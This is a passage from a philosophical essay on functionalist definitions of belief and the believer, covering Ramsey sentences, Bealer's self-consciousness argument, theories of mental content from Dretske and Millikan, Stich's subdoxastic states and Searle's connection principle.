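A physicalist who thinks a thing with parts can have beliefs still has to say what makes it a believer. Functionalists define a mental state by its typical causes and effects, and the definition includes the believer as the thing that the causes act on and that produces the effects.

Functionalists also have to define several mental states at once, because what a person does depends on several states together. Behaviourists, who thought that having a mental state was just being disposed to behave in certain ways, hoped to avoid this. Block's *What Is Functionalism?* (2007) gives the example of a behaviourist definition on which someone wants an ice-cream cone if she is disposed to grasp one when she can reach it. But she will grasp it only if she knows that it is ice cream, and not if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease. Even then, she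 may hold back because she wants to lose weight. A definition of wanting therefore has to mention beliefs, and a definition of believing has to mention wants.

Functionalists usually define mental states with a technique from the British philosopher Frank Ramsey, who showed, in work published in 1931, how to restate a scientific theory without its theoretical terms. According to Bealer's *The Self-Consciousness Argument*, the logician R. M. Martin first turned this technique into a way of defining terms in 1966, and Putnam and Lewis soon adopted it. Lewis's *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) introduces it with the example of a detective explaining a crime. Suppose the detective says that X stole the key and gave it to Y, and that Y opened the safe while X distracted the butler. He has described two people by what they did to each other and to the key, the safe and the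 butler, without naming either of them. The police may later discover that X was the cook and Y the chauffeur. Functionalists define the belief that it is raining and the wish to stay dry in the same way, and leave it to neuroscientists to find out which brain states they are.

### A definition with two states

Here is a very small psychological theory. People whose eyes are facing falling rain tend to believe it is raining. People whose skin is soaked with cold water tend to want to stay dry. People who believe it is raining and want to stay dry tend to take an umbrella.

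To turn this into a definition, we replace each mental term with a variable:

x believes that it is raining if and only if

∃S₁ ∃S₂ [ (Rain(x) ⇒ S₁(x)) & (Wet(x) ⇒ S₂(x)) & ((S₁(x) & S₂(x)) ⇒ Umbrella(x)) & S₁(x) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | whatever we are considering as a possible believer, such as Ana |
| ∃ | "there is at least one" |
| S₁, S₂ | variables for states, whatever those states turn out to be |
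| S₁(x) | x is in state S₁ |
| Rain(x) | x's eyes are facing falling rain |
| Wet(x) | cold water is soaking x's skin |
| Umbrella(x) | x's hand closes around an umbrella |
| ⇒ | "tends to bring it about that" |
| & | "and" |

In words, x believes that it is raining if there are two states, S₁ and S₂, such that facing rain tends to put x in S₁, getting soaked tends to put x in S₂, being in both tends to make x take an umbrella, and x is in S₁. To define the wish to stay dry, we change the final S₁(x) to S₂(x). The right-hand side contains no mental terms. A serious theory would need far more than two states. If Davidson was right about holism, it would have to connect the belief about rain with many others, about clouds, water and umbrellas.

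The letter x occurs eight times on the right-hand side, and it has to stand for the same thing each time. The definition therefore describes a whole system. Suppose a surgeon keeps a small piece of Ana's brain in a dish, in exactly the state it was in when she believed that it was raining. That state might be S₁, but the piece of brain can't be x, because rain doesn't affect it and it never takes an umbrella. Nor can Ana's rain state and Ben's wish to stay dry satisfy the definition between them, as long as they don't together tend to make anything happen. (If we described the inputs and outputs as signals entering and leaving a brain, Ana's whole brain might satisfy a similar definition, so it doesn't settle which physical thing the believer is.)

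It matters that x is in every clause. Block's example is a deliberately silly theory on which pin pricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes a wrinkled brow. In the formula he derives, the person in pain appears only at the end, as whoever has the state that plays this role. Block presumably means that person's own pin pricks and brow, but the formula doesn't require it. Read literally, it would count the piece of brain in the dish as being in pain if its state was one that pin pricks cause in other people. In *Self-Consciousness and Reductive Functionalism*, Båve instead puts x in every clause of the definition, and regards a definition that doesn't as too weak.

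One argument for the weaker version is that a completely paralysed man can believe that it is raining and want to stay dry without reaching for an umbrella. A functionalist who puts x in every clause has to say either that the paralysed man's states still tend to produce the movement but are blocked, or that their effects on his other states are enough. This seems plausible for a man whose other beliefs and wishes still work together, but much less so for the piece of brain.

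### Fodor's inner sentences

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor held that people think in a "language of thought", with sentences that their brains store and manipulate much as we write and rearrange sentences on paper. On his view, an organism O believes that p if and only if O stands in a certain functional relation to an inner representation s that means that p. (Theories differ on what makes s mean that p.) A different functional relation to the same s would make O wish that p.

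Philosophers often describe these relations as boxes, so that to believe that it is raining is to have a sentence in one's Belief Box that means that it is raining. The box is a metaphor for what the sentence does, since the contents of Ana's Belief Box combine with those of her Desire Box to make her act. So the reference to the organism in Fodor's schema specifies more than where the sentence is. A sentence in Ana's visual system might be inside her skull but not in her Belief Box, and then she wouldn't believe it. But after the surgeons improved the cable in Clara's case, sentences in Dennis's skull did for Clara everything that sentences in a Belief Box do.

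Neither Fodor's schema nor the Ramsey-style definition implies by itself that believers are physical. Bealer quotes Fodor as saying that a system's psychology depends "not on the stuff it is made of" but on how the stuff is put together, and as allowing that even disembodied spirits could have mental states. A physicalist definition has to add that S₁ and S₂ are physical. But Fodor's theory still conflicts with the simplicity claim. Bealer points out that a purely mental being would have nothing to write inner sentences on, and that most philosophers who believe such beings are possible think they have no parts. It is hard to see how a simple soul could have two boxes, though it could perhaps be in two states, S₁ and S₂.

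### Putnam's bees

If anything at all can take the place of x, we may find believers and sufferers where we didn't expect them. Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. He described organisms as probabilistic automata. A probabilistic automaton has a set of states, and its present state and sensory inputs together determine how likely it is to go into each possible next state and to make each possible movement. He gave four conditions:

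1. Everything that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton.
2. It has a certain kind of functional organisation.
3. It can't be divided into parts that separately have this kind of organisation.
4. It is in pain when, and only when, it receives certain sensory inputs.

Putnam admitted that the first condition is empty, because everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. He left most details of the second condition to future psychologists, but expected the organisation it requires to include something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to the body.

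The third condition is the stipulation about swarms of bees that Barnett used to argue against functionalism. Each bee presumably has sensors for damage and prefers to avoid it. A swarm also responds to attack and moves away from danger, and the second condition does not exclude a system whose parts fly about separately. Without a further rule, we might have to say that when a bear attacks ten thousand bees, the swarm suffers in addition to each bee. The third condition is meant to rule out the swarm as a sufferer.

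Taken literally, the stipulation doesn't do this very well. The swarm together with its honeycomb divides into bees and wax. The wax has no organisation of the relevant kind, so not all the parts in this division qualify, and the third condition doesn't exclude the hive. A stronger condition, on which nothing feels pain if any part of it qualifies, would exclude the hive, but it would also imply that Ana never feels pain, because all of Ana except her left little finger seems to have the right organisation. Putnam could probably find wording that avoids both results, but he would need a reason for it besides getting the right answer about bees.

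Pruss (2004) raises a related puzzle in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, arguing that if someone made a molecule-by-molecule copy of a person, standard functionalism would imply that there were three persons, or perhaps only one, when there should be two. The third might be the pair itself. If the original and the copy behaved in step, the pair would also pass from state to state in the same pattern. Putnam's condition would exclude the pair, since the pair divides into two people who each qualify.

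Putnam's condition is harder to accept for belief than for pain. Even if companies don't literally have beliefs, Clara, Dennis and Bill seemed to make up one believer when the improved cable connected them, and each of them could go on believing things if someone cut it. If we extended the condition to belief, the three of them couldn't make up one believer, even if their states affected one another exactly as one person's do. Extending it seems to abandon the functionalist idea that only causal roles matter, so a functionalist about belief probably shouldn't do so.

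### Other states of the same person

Sydney Shoemaker thought that the definition of a mental state has to mention its owner, because a mental state has its effects by combining with other states "of the same person" (quoted in Olson 2002, *What does Functionalism Tell Us about Personal Identity?*). Eric Olson, who rejects much of what Shoemaker infers from this, explains the idea with hunger. Hunger typically results from low blood sugar, and it tends to make you eat if you believe that there is food in front of you and you have no competing goals. The low blood sugar, the belief and the eating all have to be yours.

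Shoemaker thought that properties in general are defined partly by what the things that have them would do. Whether a piece of metal is elastic or malleable depends on what that same piece would do after you bent it and let go. Similarly, a state is the belief that it is raining partly because it would combine with its owner's wish to stay dry. So the belief needs an owner because of the kind of state it is. This explains why Shoemaker compared experiences to the bending of a branch and complained that Parfit treated them like bricks.

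Shoemaker's view also explains the one-subject claim without appealing to a soul. In the first version of the cable between Ana and Ben, Ana's belief about Mondays has an odd effect on Ben. That effect isn't one of those that make it the belief it is, so it is no more a counterexample than a headache Ana gives Ben by shouting. If her beliefs regularly had their defining effects through Ben's wishes and actions, Shoemaker would have reason to say that Ana and Ben were a single subject with two bodies. So on his view the one-subject claim is true, but it doesn't rule out any physical system as a subject.

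Shoemaker also concluded that a subject must last as long as its states keep leading to one another. A state's causes come before it and its effects come after it, and they all have to belong to the same subject. Suppose that the particles now making up Ana's body form a mass of matter that exists only as long as those particles stick together. Because she is always gaining and losing particles, she consists of a different mass every fraction of a second. None of these masses can be hungry, because each would be gone by the time the hunger led to eating. Olson thinks this reasoning leads to the incredible result that no living animal has mental states. This dispute is about which physical thing the subject is.

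In Kant's elastic-ball example, each substance in a series passes its thoughts on to the next, and the last one seems to remember having had them all. On Shoemaker's view, thoughts that lead to one another in the defining way have a single subject. If he is right, the thinker would be something that the substances successively make up, as masses of matter successively make up Ana, and not any one of the substances. Ewing would get the enduring thinker he wanted, but it could be made of different things at different times, so it would not serve his purpose.

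### Is the definition circular?

Shoemaker's account contains the phrase "the same person", and a person is something that has beliefs and other mental states. So it seems we have to know what a believer is to say what a belief is, and vice versa. McDowell and Lowe made similar complaints about reductionism.

Functionalists had already faced a version of this complaint that concerned only the states, since they explained beliefs by what people want and wants by what people believe. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong replied, in a passage that Block quotes, that this isn't circular and shows only that the concepts must be "introduced together or not at all". Similarly, the detective explains who X is partly by what X gave to Y, and who Y is partly by what Y received from X. His story isn't circular because the key, the safe and the butler connect it to things that everyone already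 understands. Rain, wet skin and umbrellas do the same in the toy theory. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), Lewis noted that a new scientific theory is our only clue to the meaning of its new terms, and that this method makes the theory's implicit definition of them explicit.

The same reply works for the believer, at least to begin with. The toy definition doesn't contain the phrase "the same person", only the letter x repeated. We can check whether its clauses are true of Ana without first knowing that she is a believer, and if they are, that makes her one. Block describes a Coke machine with two states. Part of what makes a state the first one is that a nickel moves the machine from it to the second. To understand this, we need to know that the machine that gets the nickel is the one that changes state, but we don't need a prior idea of a subject of Coke-machine states.

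The circularity charge can be raised again by asking what x may stand for. Suppose it may stand for anything, including the pair of Ana and Ben. Ana works by the window, Ben works by the umbrella stand, and Ana always tells Ben when it rains. If we count the pair as facing rain when Ana does and as taking an umbrella when Ben does, then Ana's state and Ben's wish to stay dry may satisfy the toy definition. We could avoid this by restricting x to thinking beings, as Båve does, but then we seem to need the idea of a thinker to understand the definition. Or we could follow Putnam and restrict x to whole organisms. This isn't circular, since a biologist can identify an organism without knowing anything about beliefs, but it excludes Fodor's disembodied spirits simply because they have no bodies.

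A better answer is to let x stand for anything and rely on the rest of the theory. The pair satisfies the toy definition only because the toy theory has so few clauses. A full theory would also say, for example, that people who believe two things tend to notice when the two conflict, and that someone who learns she was wrong tends to revise what she inferred from her mistake. Ana's beliefs and Ben's mostly don't affect one another, so the pair would fail nearly all of these clauses. It would pass them all only if we connected Ana and Ben as thoroughly as the improved cable connected Clara, Dennis and Bill. The requirement that the states share a subject is then just the requirement that they all work together in this way.

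One might also doubt whether the outputs are really non-mental. "Ana takes an umbrella" describes something she does, and if Ben closed her fingers around the handle, she wouldn't have taken it. This is why the toy definition mentions only a hand closing. A functionalist has to add that x's own nerves and muscles produce the movement, but whether the hand is x's in this sense is a bodily fact that a surgeon can establish. I don't think any of this forces the functionalist to presuppose the idea of a subject, though it won't satisfy people who already think that agency can't consist of events.

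McDowell's complaint was also about what we have to understand first. Parfit replies that reductionists needn't say we start with reductionist concepts and construct the concept of a person from them, since we begin by learning the ordinary concept. Functionalists can likewise accept that children learn to say that someone believes something long before they could follow a Ramsey-style definition, because functionalism is meant to explain what believing is, not how anyone learns the word.

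### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

George Bealer argued in 1997 that definitions of this kind fail when people think about their own minds. Most objections to functionalism rely on a claim that functionalists deny, such as that a system could have all the right causes and effects yet feel nothing. Bealer argues from premises that he thinks functionalists accept.

The toy definition treated believing that it is raining as a single state. A full theory would treat believing as a relation between a believer and a content, because Ana can believe many different things. Applied to belief, Bealer's argument runs as follows:

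1. A complete theory of the mind has to include something about how people know their own minds, such as this principle. If x believes something and reflects on it, then x believes that x believes something.
2. To get a definition, we replace "believes" with a variable R and "reflects" with a variable I, wherever they occur. The principle becomes: if x bears R to something and x has I, then x bears R to the content that x bears R to something.
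3. The definition is then that x believes q if and only if there are physical R and I that fit the whole theory, and x bears R to q.
4. Suppose that Ana believes that the shop is shut and reflects on it. Then there is some physical relation that fits the theory and that she bears to this content. Call it N. By the principle in step 2, she also bears N to the content that she bears N to something.
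5. By the definition, Ana believes whatever she bears N to. So she believes that she bears N to something.

Suppose N is the relation in Ana's brain that plays the role of believing. According to functionalists, to believe something is to stand in some relation or other that plays this role, so N itself isn't believing. Ana should have come to believe that she has a belief, but the definition implies that she has come to believe something about N. The same problem arises with pain. If the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres plays the role of pain in Ana, the definition implies that when she reflects on her pain, she will think that her C-fibres are firing, which people don't find out by introspection.

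Steps 4 and 5 don't apply if no physical relation fits the theory. But then nothing satisfies the right-hand side of the definition, so the definition implies that nobody believes anything.

Lewis might have tried to accept the conclusion. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), he argued that an experience is whatever has a certain causal role, that physical states have those roles, and that experiences are therefore physical states. If pain in humans is the firing of C-fibres, then a thought about that firing is a thought about pain, even if Ana doesn't think of it as the firing of anything. Båve agrees that this makes the result harmless for people who identify mental properties with physical ones. Bealer replies that it makes agreement impossible. Ana and a Martian with no neurons could each notice that they are thinking and conclude that someone thinks something. It seems obvious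 that they have reached the same conclusion, but they haven't if Ana's is about the physical relation in her and the Martian's is about a different one in Martians. Someone could say that the Martian only does something similar to thinking, but then Martians would not be intelligent, however cleverly they behaved.

Bealer doesn't think inner sentences help. Fodor could say that when Ana reflects, she gets a sentence in her Belief Box that contains an inner word for believing, and this sentence needn't mention her neurons. But we then have to say what makes this word mean *believing*. If believing is having a sentence with a certain meaning in one's Belief Box, we need to know what all the inner sentences mean, including those that contain the word. We also can't proceed in stages, starting with beliefs that aren't about beliefs, then adding beliefs about those, and so on. When Descartes thinks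 that he is thinking something, his thought is about thinking in general, and his having it is enough to make it true, so it doesn't belong to any one stage.

Bealer recommends instead letting the variables stand for mental properties themselves. Then x believes q if there are properties and relations of any kind that fit the theory, and x stands in the right relation to q. Believing is now one of the relations that R can stand for, and Ana's belief about her beliefs has the right content. But the definition relies on believing as something that already exists, so it no longer constructs believing out of physical states. Bealer infers that the physical facts about Ana don't imply by logic and definition that she has beliefs, and that the connection between those facts and her beliefs is a law of nature.

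Shoemaker had defended the reductive kind of definition, but switched to the nonreductive kind in 2001 in response to Bealer's argument. His account of ownership doesn't depend on which kind is right. In both, x occurs in every clause, and a belief is a state that would combine with other states of x. Bealer's argument threatens the claim that the states in the system are nothing more than their physical realisers and the roles those realisers play, but it doesn't show that there must be a believer over and above the system.

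### Tooley's criticism

The philosopher Michael Tooley thinks Bealer made a mistake in step 2, when he replaced "believes" inside the clause that says what x believes. Philosophers have long known that words in that position need care. If Ana believes that the smartest spy is a spy, it doesn't follow that there is someone she believes to be a spy, because she may have no idea who the smartest spy is. According to Tooley, a mental word in a psychological theory stands for a property when we use it to say what causes what, and for a concept when we use it to say what someone thinks. He therefore thinks a definition needs separate variables for properties and concepts, and he argues that Bealer's conclusion doesn't follow if we use both.

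To show that Bealer's reasoning was flawed, Tooley applied it to an invented physical term, "detectably water-soluble". A substance would have this property because of its molecules, and nobody would expect a deep difficulty in defining it. If Bealer's reasoning were sound, it would show that Ramsey's method can't define this term either.

Bealer (2001), in a reply also called *The Self-Consciousness Argument*, answers that this doesn't help reductive functionalists, who have to say what the concept variables stand for. If the variables stand for concepts of physical realisers, Ana's belief about her beliefs is once again about the wrong thing. If they stand for mental concepts, such as the concept of believing, the definition includes the mental from the start. Tooley intended the mental concepts, so Bealer says that Tooley's definition is only a more complicated version of the nonreductive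 one Bealer had recommended. As for "detectably water-soluble", Bealer thinks that chemists would define it directly by its molecular structure, as they define water, without Ramsey's method.

He also denies that the argument depends on how words behave after "believes that", since it can be stated in terms of the properties people attribute to themselves. If Ana is in pain and reflects, she will attribute to herself the property of being in pain. The property she attributes is the one she has, and we can replace "the property of being in pain" with any other phrase that picks it out, such as "the mental property that philosophers mention most often". If we replace the phrase with a variable, it follows that Ana attributes to herself the property of having firing C-fibres.

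Tooley's other objection was to principles like the one in step 1. He argued that if reflecting on a thought always made you think that you were having it, you would then have to think that you were thinking *that*, and so on forever. Bealer's answer seems right. The principle he needs says only that if you are thinking something and reflecting, you will think that you are thinking something. That thought is itself a case of thinking something, so applying the principle again gives you the same thought. Tooley also suggested that some animals feel pain and believe that they do, but can't have conscious thoughts, so a definition of pain shouldn't mention such thoughts. Bealer replies that he is criticising the definition of being aware of one's own mental states, and an animal that had this awareness couldn't also lack the capacity for it. He adds that Lewis and Shoemaker both thought that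 the functional role of many mental states includes making us aware of them.

Functionalists may still have an answer to Bealer's reply if they can explain in functional terms what a concept is, as Båve tries to do. He agrees that Bealer has refuted the standard definitions, but thinks Bealer assumes that the content of the word "pain" is the property of being in pain. According to conceptual role semantics, a concept's role in thinking makes it the concept it is. The concept of *and*, for example, is whatever takes you from believing two things separately to believing them together, and back again. The concept of pain would be whatever typically enters your beliefs about yourself when you are in pain and wonder whether you are, and has the right further effects on what you infer. Replacing mental terms with variables then gives the result that Ana's C-fibres cause her to have a belief that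 contains a concept with this role, but the definition doesn't make the C-fibres part of the belief's content.

Båve's principle also requires that Ana's belief contain a concept by which she thinks of herself as "I". Ana might see a woman in a shop mirror getting wet and think, "That woman is getting wet", without realising that she is the woman. That thought would probably make her want to shout a warning, whereas "I am getting wet" would make her reach for her own umbrella. A functionalist can say that the concept expressed by "I" is the one whose presence in x's beliefs tends to make x act in the second way, and here too the believer is the x that recurs in the definition. This role seems easy enough to describe, though it doesn't explain why thinking of oneself should feel like anything.

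Båve's reply requires the theory to leave out the statement that the concept of pain refers to pain. If the theory included it, we would have to replace "pain" there as well, and Ana's concept would refer to C-fibres firing. He therefore has to say that a concept's role is enough to identify it, and that the concept refers to whatever best fits the beliefs in which it occurs. He claims to have shown only that Bealer hasn't ruled out the programme, not that the whole programme will work. If a state's role in Ana's thinking can't determine what the state is about, functionalists will again have no answer to Bealer.

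## Can a brain state have content without being anyone's belief?

Båve's answer to Bealer works only if something makes a state in Ana's head be about the shop. Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher who defends dualism, thinks that no physical state could be about anything. In *Against Materialism* (2006), he says a materialist must take a belief to be a long-standing event or structure in the nervous system that involves many neurons. This structure has electrochemical properties, such as how its neurons connect and how fast they fire. If it is a belief, it also has a content, for example that Marcel Proust is a subtler writer than Louis L'Amour, who wrote popular Westerns. Plantinga says that however precisely we measured the electrochemical properties, we would find no hint of this or any other content.

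He doesn't think this is mere ignorance. He doesn't know how light on the retina produces a signal to the brain, but he knows that it does. He thinks we can see that a brain state couldn't have content, as we can see that the number seven couldn't weigh five pounds. So either there are no beliefs or materialism is false, and obviously there are beliefs.

Ana's belief about the 901 doors may have no neural structure of its own, but Plantinga can still ask how the stored beliefs behind it get their content.

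Van Inwagen, a materialist, agrees that a thinking physical thing is mysterious, but he finds a thinking non-physical thing just as mysterious. He says we overlook this because we can picture how physical things work and can't picture anything else. Plantinga replies that his argument doesn't depend on what we can picture, since nobody can clearly picture a thousand-sided figure and nobody thinks such figures are impossible. He also says that thinking is basic to a soul, as negative charge is basic to an electron. A soul doesn't think by means of parts, and in his view it makes no sense to ask how an electron manages to have its charge.

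This position is consistent, but it doesn't explain how a soul's thoughts come to be about Proust. The argument for dualism therefore depends on our really seeing that a physical thing couldn't have such thoughts. Plantinga warns that we could confuse failing to see that something is possible with seeing that it is impossible, though he thinks we are unlikely to make this mistake. He also admits that it is less clear that a physical thing couldn't have such thoughts than that a proposition couldn't be red.

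One reason for doubt is that all the measurements Plantinga lists are of the neurons themselves. Examining the paper and ink of a perfectly forged banknote wouldn't reveal the forgery, because whether a banknote is genuine depends on where it came from. If content similarly depends on how a brain state is related to other things, we shouldn't expect to find it by looking at the neurons.

### The frog and the pellet

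When a fly passes in front of a frog, the frog's brain shows a certain pattern of firing, and philosophers often call the mechanism that produces it a fly detector. The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that content begins with cases like this. Smoke indicates fire and deer tracks indicate deer, whether or not anyone notices. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he defined this relation in terms of probability. Roughly, a signal r carries the information that something is F if it is certain to be F given the signal, P(F | r) = 1, but would not be certain to be F without it.

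The content of the frog's detector doesn't depend on anyone interpreting it. Plantinga considers the objection that a sentence stored on a computer disk is a physical thing with content. He answers that the sentence has only derived content, because people who already have thoughts use it in a certain way. This is a good answer for disks, but nobody assigned a meaning to the frog's neurons.

Dretske's definition has trouble with mistakes. Frogs also snap at small dark pellets if an experimenter moves them past at the right speed. Suppose that flies cause 990 of a thousand firings and pellets cause the other 10. Then P(fly | r) = 0.99, which is less than 1, so the firing doesn't carry the information that there is a fly. But P(fly or pellet | r) = 1, so it does carry the information that there is a fly or a pellet, which is true every time. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 doesn't help much.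 The firing would then carry both pieces of information, and we would have no reason to take the narrower one as its content. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It matters because beliefs can be false. If the grocer has only blown a fuse, Ana is wrong to think the shop is shut, and we don't say that she correctly believed that it was shut or had blown a fuse.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske answered that a state can acquire the function of indicating something and then fail to perform it. A jay that gets sick after eating monarch butterflies learns to avoid them, because an inner state that indicated monarchs comes to control its behavior. When a harmless lookalike triggers that state, the state fails to perform its function. Dretske thought that beliefs require this kind of learning, so he wouldn't have counted an inborn fly detector as a belief.

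Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, looked instead at what uses a state. Animals still have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is the function of a heart, even one that is failing. The frog's firing pattern controls its tongue, and snapping helped the frog's ancestors when it brought them food. On this account, the pattern therefore represents food, and when a pellet sets it off, it misrepresents the pellet as food. A signal also needn't be reliable to have content. A beaver slaps the water with its tail to warn of danger, and the slap would still mean danger if most of the alarms were false, as long as the true ones saved enough beavers.

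Critics say that a state's function doesn't settle its content. In the frog's pond, flies, food and small dark moving things usually went together, so a mechanism that responded to any one of them would have helped equally. Millikan replies that only food explains why snapping was useful. Her answer is definite but odd, since the frog can't distinguish food from pellets. Some marine bacteria raise the same question. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which for them is downwards, away from the oxygen that harms them. On Millikan's account, the magnets represent oxygen-free water, although they don't respond to oxygen.

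Functions also depend on history. Davidson imagined a bolt of lightning that happened to turn the matter in a swamp into an exact physical copy of him. Because the copy has no history, Millikan's account implies that none of its states are about anything, even though it would talk just as he did. Her defenders accept this and point out that, by the same reasoning, nothing in its chest would have the function of pumping. Most people find it easier to accept that the copy's heart has no function than that its thoughts aren't about anything.

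Even if we set Swampman aside, explaining how a brain state can be about flies is far from explaining how one can be about Proust. Millikan offers part of an explanation. A honeybee's dance can direct other bees to a patch of flowers that no bee has danced about before, because the whole system of dances has the function of matching directions and distances. Similarly, people might think new thoughts by recombining old elements. But this doesn't explain how the elements came to stand for subtlety, or for the number seven, which, unlike a fly, can't be eaten and doesn't cause anything. So these theories do better at answering the claim that no physical thing could be about anything than at explaining how a brain state could be about Proust.

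Veit (2022), in *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars*, is more pessimistic. Naturalists have been trying for over forty years to explain how mental representations get their meaning, and he argues that they should now take seriously the view that nothing has content, not even sentences. He thinks neuroscientists could carry on as before, because they mostly use "representation" to mean a correlation or similarity. He may be right about neuroscientists, but the view would not help a physicalist answer Plantinga, who said that if materialism is true there are no beliefs. She would be agreeing with him, and would also have to say that Ana has never believed anything about the shop.

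### What Ana's visual system knows

If a firing pattern in a frog or a magnet in a bacterium has content, content is common in nature, and most of it belongs to states that no one would call beliefs. Parts of Ana's body monitor the salt in her blood. Plantinga says that when the salt in his own blood is too low, neither he nor his blood believes anything about it. He concludes that a theory of indicators isn't a theory of belief. A physicalist can agree, but then she has to explain what turns a state with content into a belief.

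In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Daniel Dennett distinguished two levels of explanation for what people do, the personal and the subpersonal. If Ana pulls her hand off a hot stove, the personal explanation is that it hurt. If someone asks how she could tell that it hurt, there is no further personal explanation, because she just felt it. Any further explanation is subpersonal and describes nerves and signals, none of which is in pain. States that store information about salt or retinal images belong to the subpersonal level.

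Psychologists often describe both kinds of state as representations or stored information, so it isn't obvious that the difference matters to them. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argues that it does. He uses "subdoxastic" for states that help cause beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. One of his examples is grammar. After seeing a few grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, people can usually classify new ones quite consistently, but they can't say how. Suppose a mechanism in Ana's brain does this by consulting stored rules. (Stich suspects the truth is more complicated.) She uses the rules all day, but it seems wrong to say she believes them.

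Stich thinks that two features of beliefs explain this reaction. The first is conscious access. If a normal adult believes something and is paying attention, she will generally say so when asked, and even if she keeps quiet, the thought will usually come to her. He allows that something might block this in unusual cases, such as the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis. But Ana, like other speakers, can't report the rules of her grammar, even though nothing is blocking her.

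He calls the second feature inferential integration. Nearly any belief can help to produce nearly any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose r is one of Ana's stored rules, and she comes to believe that if r is a rule of English, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She won't conclude that he is mistaken. A linguist who had read about r and believed it would probably draw the conclusion immediately.

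An early stage of vision shows the isolation more clearly. The psychologist Béla Julesz gave people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one for each eye. The pattern looked flat when the copies were identical, but when he shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section seemed to float in front of the rest or behind it. Presumably some state in the visual system represents how far a dot on one retina is out of line with the matching dot on the other. As far as we know, this state leads only to beliefs about how things look, mainly how far away, and no belief can produce it. But someone could also come to believe the same fact by reading an instrument or asking an optician, and could then use that belief in reasoning about anything.

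In Stich's third example, a state may be isolated from a person's beliefs without being inaccessible to him. Eckhard Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a girl, in one of which he had enlarged her pupils. The men found her more attractive in that one but couldn't say why. Some of them would probably have noticed the pupils if he had asked about them, so they may not have lacked access as Ana lacks access to her grammar. Stich admits that we are less confident here that the men didn't already believe the pupils were larger. He thinks we hesitate to say they did because the state is isolated. A man who also believed that the girl's earlobes were larger in the retouched photograph wouldn't have concluded that several of her features were larger. On Stich's view, a question about the pupils would have led the men to form a new belief, not recall an old one.

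### When a representation becomes a belief

A physicalist can build on this by saying that a state with content is a belief when the system can use it in the rest of its reasoning and in deciding what to do. The state that registers the dots is in Ana, but the belief about Mondays is *hers* because it can combine with her other beliefs and wishes and lead her to a different shop. Fodor's Belief Box described the same condition. A system can use a state more or less widely, so this proposal also explains why the men in Hess's experiment are a difficult case.

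A physicalist who wants to explain beliefs as integrated representations can't accept everything in Stich's paper. Stich says that to call a state a representation of some fact is to say that it resembles the belief in that fact, in its causes, inferential links or other effects. He adds that how close the resemblance must be depends on one's purposes. If so, we need to know what beliefs are before we can say what representations are. The physicalist therefore needs a different theory of representation, like Dretske's or Millikan's.

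Stich's dispute with the American philosopher Gilbert Harman affects the one-subject claim. Harman thought that we see depth by inferring it from cues such as overlapping surfaces, that this inference begins with the stimulation of the retina, and that only beliefs can take part in inferences. So he accepted that retinal stimulations are beliefs. Stich thinks it is more sensible to say that states other than beliefs can take part in inferences. He regards it as an empirical question whether visual processing is similar enough to ordinary reasoning to count as inference.

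If visual processing involves inference, there are inferences inside Ana that she doesn't make. It is reasonable to say that her visual system makes them, and its parts are connected closely enough, but nobody thinks a visual system is a thinker. A defender of the one-subject claim can restrict it to beliefs and conscious thoughts. Or she can agree with Marcus that nothing is an inference unless someone accepts the conclusion because they understand that it follows, in which case vision involves no inferences.

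Declan Smithies, in a post about his 2019 book that is also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argues that conscious access is the only one of Stich's two features that matters. He starts by observing that beliefs are open to rational criticism. It is irrational to believe two things that obviously conflict, but it is not irrational for a speaker to believe that English has no rule r while her brain relies on r to understand what people say. To explain this difference, Smithies imagines cases in which a state has only one of Stich's features.

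Suppose Ana is disposed to judge that r is a rule whenever she considers the question, but never draws any conclusions from it. She believes that if r is a rule then Chomsky is mistaken, yet she doesn't infer that he is. Smithies thinks she is being irrational, which shows that she believes r is a rule. Now suppose instead that the stored rule leads her to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, although she isn't disposed to judge that r is a rule. Smithies thinks this is irrational too, because as far as she can tell she has no reason for her conclusion. So the stored rule isn't a belief, even though it takes part in her reasoning.

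The second case resembles Clara's hunch, when the cable gave her a conclusion but not the premises. It shows that a state can feed into an inference without being a belief. But a single inference isn't integration in Stich's sense. If the rule fed into Ana's reasoning in every way that her beliefs do, it would also affect her answer when someone asked whether r was a rule, and then she would have access to it. So full integration is hard to separate from access.

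For Smithies, having access to a belief means being disposed to have a conscious experience of judging, not just being able to answer questions, and he thinks that a creature with no conscious experience couldn't have beliefs. His reason is that a belief can justify other beliefs only if it also justifies the believer in thinking that she has it. Otherwise someone could be justified in believing "The shop is shut, and I have no justification for believing so", which seems absurd. A functionalist may grant that people must be able to tell what they believe, but this doesn't explain why telling has to involve an experience. She could say, as Båve does, that it requires only a further belief with the right role.

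### Searle's connection principle

John Searle goes further than Smithies, because he thinks that consciousness is necessary for content as well as for belief. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he defends the connection principle, which holds that an unconscious state can be about something only if it could in principle become conscious. He accepts that Ana has beliefs while she is asleep, since they could come to mind in the morning. But the rules of grammar that linguists ascribe to her never could, so on his view she has no such mental states, only brain processes that work *as if* they followed rules.

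Searle's argument depends on the fact that whenever we think of something, we think of it in a particular way, which he calls the thought's aspectual shape. Ana can want some water without wanting any H₂O, if she doesn't know that they are the same, although the same glass would satisfy either wish. Searle thinks that no facts about her behaviour or her neurons could by themselves make it true that she wants one and not the other. But when a wish is unconscious, he argues, nothing is there except neurons. He concludes that an unconscious wish has its shape only because it is the kind of brain state that can cause a conscious wish with that shape.

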